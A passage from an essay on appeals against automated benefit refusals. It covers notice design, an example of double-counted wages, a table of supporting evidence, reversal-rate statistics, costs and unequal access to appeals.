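One reply to Green is that people can catch errors under the right conditions, as Allegheny's call screeners did. This supports his demand for evidence more than it refutes his objection, since an agency would have to show that its own staff work under those conditions. Another reply, from Stewart, is that testing the system produces results regulators can check. A company would find it harder to dismiss Maria's two scores than a general complaint that its hiring test was unfair. But Stewart accepts that an organisation could comply with such a procedure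 without changing its behaviour.

Huang and Grote raise a different concern, that people lose some control over their lives if they cannot challenge decisions about them and must rely entirely on experts and regulators to assess the system. Even a well-tested system will make mistakes that only the person affected can explain.

Green's objection is strongest when an agency uses appeals in place of testing, and much weaker when the agency tests the software before launch and agrees in advance on when to stop using it. For example, the agency could promise to suspend automatic refusals if a random audit found that more than 5 percent were wrong. It would then have to act even if very few people appealed.

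### A design for a benefit refusal

Suppose an agency's software stops Samira's housing benefit because her recorded income for March is £2,400, above the limit of £2,000. She actually earned £1,200. Her employer had changed payroll companies that month, and both companies reported the same wages.

A counterfactual explanation might state that Samira would have kept her benefit if her income had been £400 lower. This correctly describes how the software decides, but it could lead her to cut her hours instead of appealing. A more useful notice would list both reports of £1,200, name the companies that sent them and state the limit. She could then see at once that the agency had counted her wages twice.

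Samira replies to the text message with a photograph of her payslip, and a case worker calls to confirm that she wants to appeal. Her benefit continues in the meantime. Before seeing the software's figure, a reviewer who had no part in the original decision looks at the payslip and writes down what Samira earned. The reviewer then restores her entitlement and corrects her record. The agency also searches for other people whose employers changed payroll companies and reopens any decisions that contain the same mistake.

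The table shows how much evidence supports each part of this design.

| Feature | Evidence | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Notices by post and text, with a deadline that starts on delivery | Inferred | Michigan notices that never reached people |
| A specific reason, with the facts behind it | Partly tested | Yurrita and colleagues found that people wanted this; the loan study found that explanations improved ratings of the information |
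| Access to the agency's record | Inferred | The argument by Huang and Grote, and the court cases studied by Stewart |
| Filing by text, with help from a case worker | Inferred | Interviews about what people would want |
| A right to appeal | Tested for perceived fairness, with mixed results | The loan and content moderation experiments |
| A person who makes the final decision | Tested for perceived fairness | The 2025 holiday rental survey |
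| A reviewer who answers before seeing the software's result | Tested in a different task | The experiment with meal pictures |
| Payments during the appeal and automatic correction of records | Inferred | Problems that people faced in Michigan |
| A search for similar errors | Inferred | Faults that affected many Michigan claimants |

None of this evidence shows how many more wrong refusals the full design would correct. To find out, the agency could introduce the design in some randomly chosen offices first and audit refusals in those offices and the others, including refusals that nobody appealed.

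### What the agency should publish

The agency should publish the numbers of refusals, appeals, and reversals, and the share of notices that reached people. It should report these separately for decisions made by software and by staff. People also need to know how long a review takes and, if they win, how long the money takes to arrive.

The agency could estimate how many errors the appeals miss by regularly auditing a random sample of refusals. It should publish this estimate beside the reversal rate, along with the causes of the errors and the number of similar cases it has corrected. If it publishes only the reversal rate, an improvement in the process could look like a decline.

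In a hypothetical case, better notices and a simpler form increase the number of appeals from 400 to 2,000, and each appeal takes a reviewer two hours.

| | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 400 | 2,000 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 200 | 600 |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 30% |
| Reviewers' time | 800 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Time for each correction | 4 hours | 6.7 hours |

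The reversal rate falls because the new process attracts more weak claims, but three times as many people get a wrong refusal corrected. Whether this justifies another 3,200 hours of work depends on how much harm the errors do, which can range from a one-pound underpayment to the loss of a month's rent and possible eviction.

### What it would cost

Reviewers could save time by handling simple errors separately. If half of the 2,000 appeals needed only a 15-minute record check, the total review time would fall from 4,000 hours to 2,250. Correcting Samira's duplicate wages, for example, doesn't require a hearing. The agency should still let people ask for a full review if the quick check goes against them.

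Stewart expects demand for appeals to be manageable, noting that Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes each year, equal to 4 percent of people who use credit. Organisations spend roughly $5 to $10 on each dispute. But many people who use credit have nothing to dispute in a given year, so the 4 percent figure probably understates the share of people who would appeal after losing a benefit. A two-hour review by a trained official would also cost much more than $10.

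An accessible appeal process will attract some weak claims, because people often can't tell whether they have a good case until someone explains the rule. A fee would discourage some of these claims, but it would also discourage people who have just lost their income. A clear notice works better, since someone who sees that the agency has her correct income and applied the right limit may decide not to appeal.

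Unequal use is harder to solve. People with more time, education or professional help will probably find it easier to gather evidence, and Stewart acknowledges that many people would need help to use a system for testing decisions. The agency could compare appeal rates among refused claimants by language, disability and age, then use its random audits to find which groups have the most uncorrected errors. If people who speak little English rarely appeal but their refusals are often wrong, translated notices and more case workers would be a sensible first step. For the most harmful decisions, such as those that could leave someone homeless, a person at the agency could review every refusal before it takes effect, without the claimant having to appeal.
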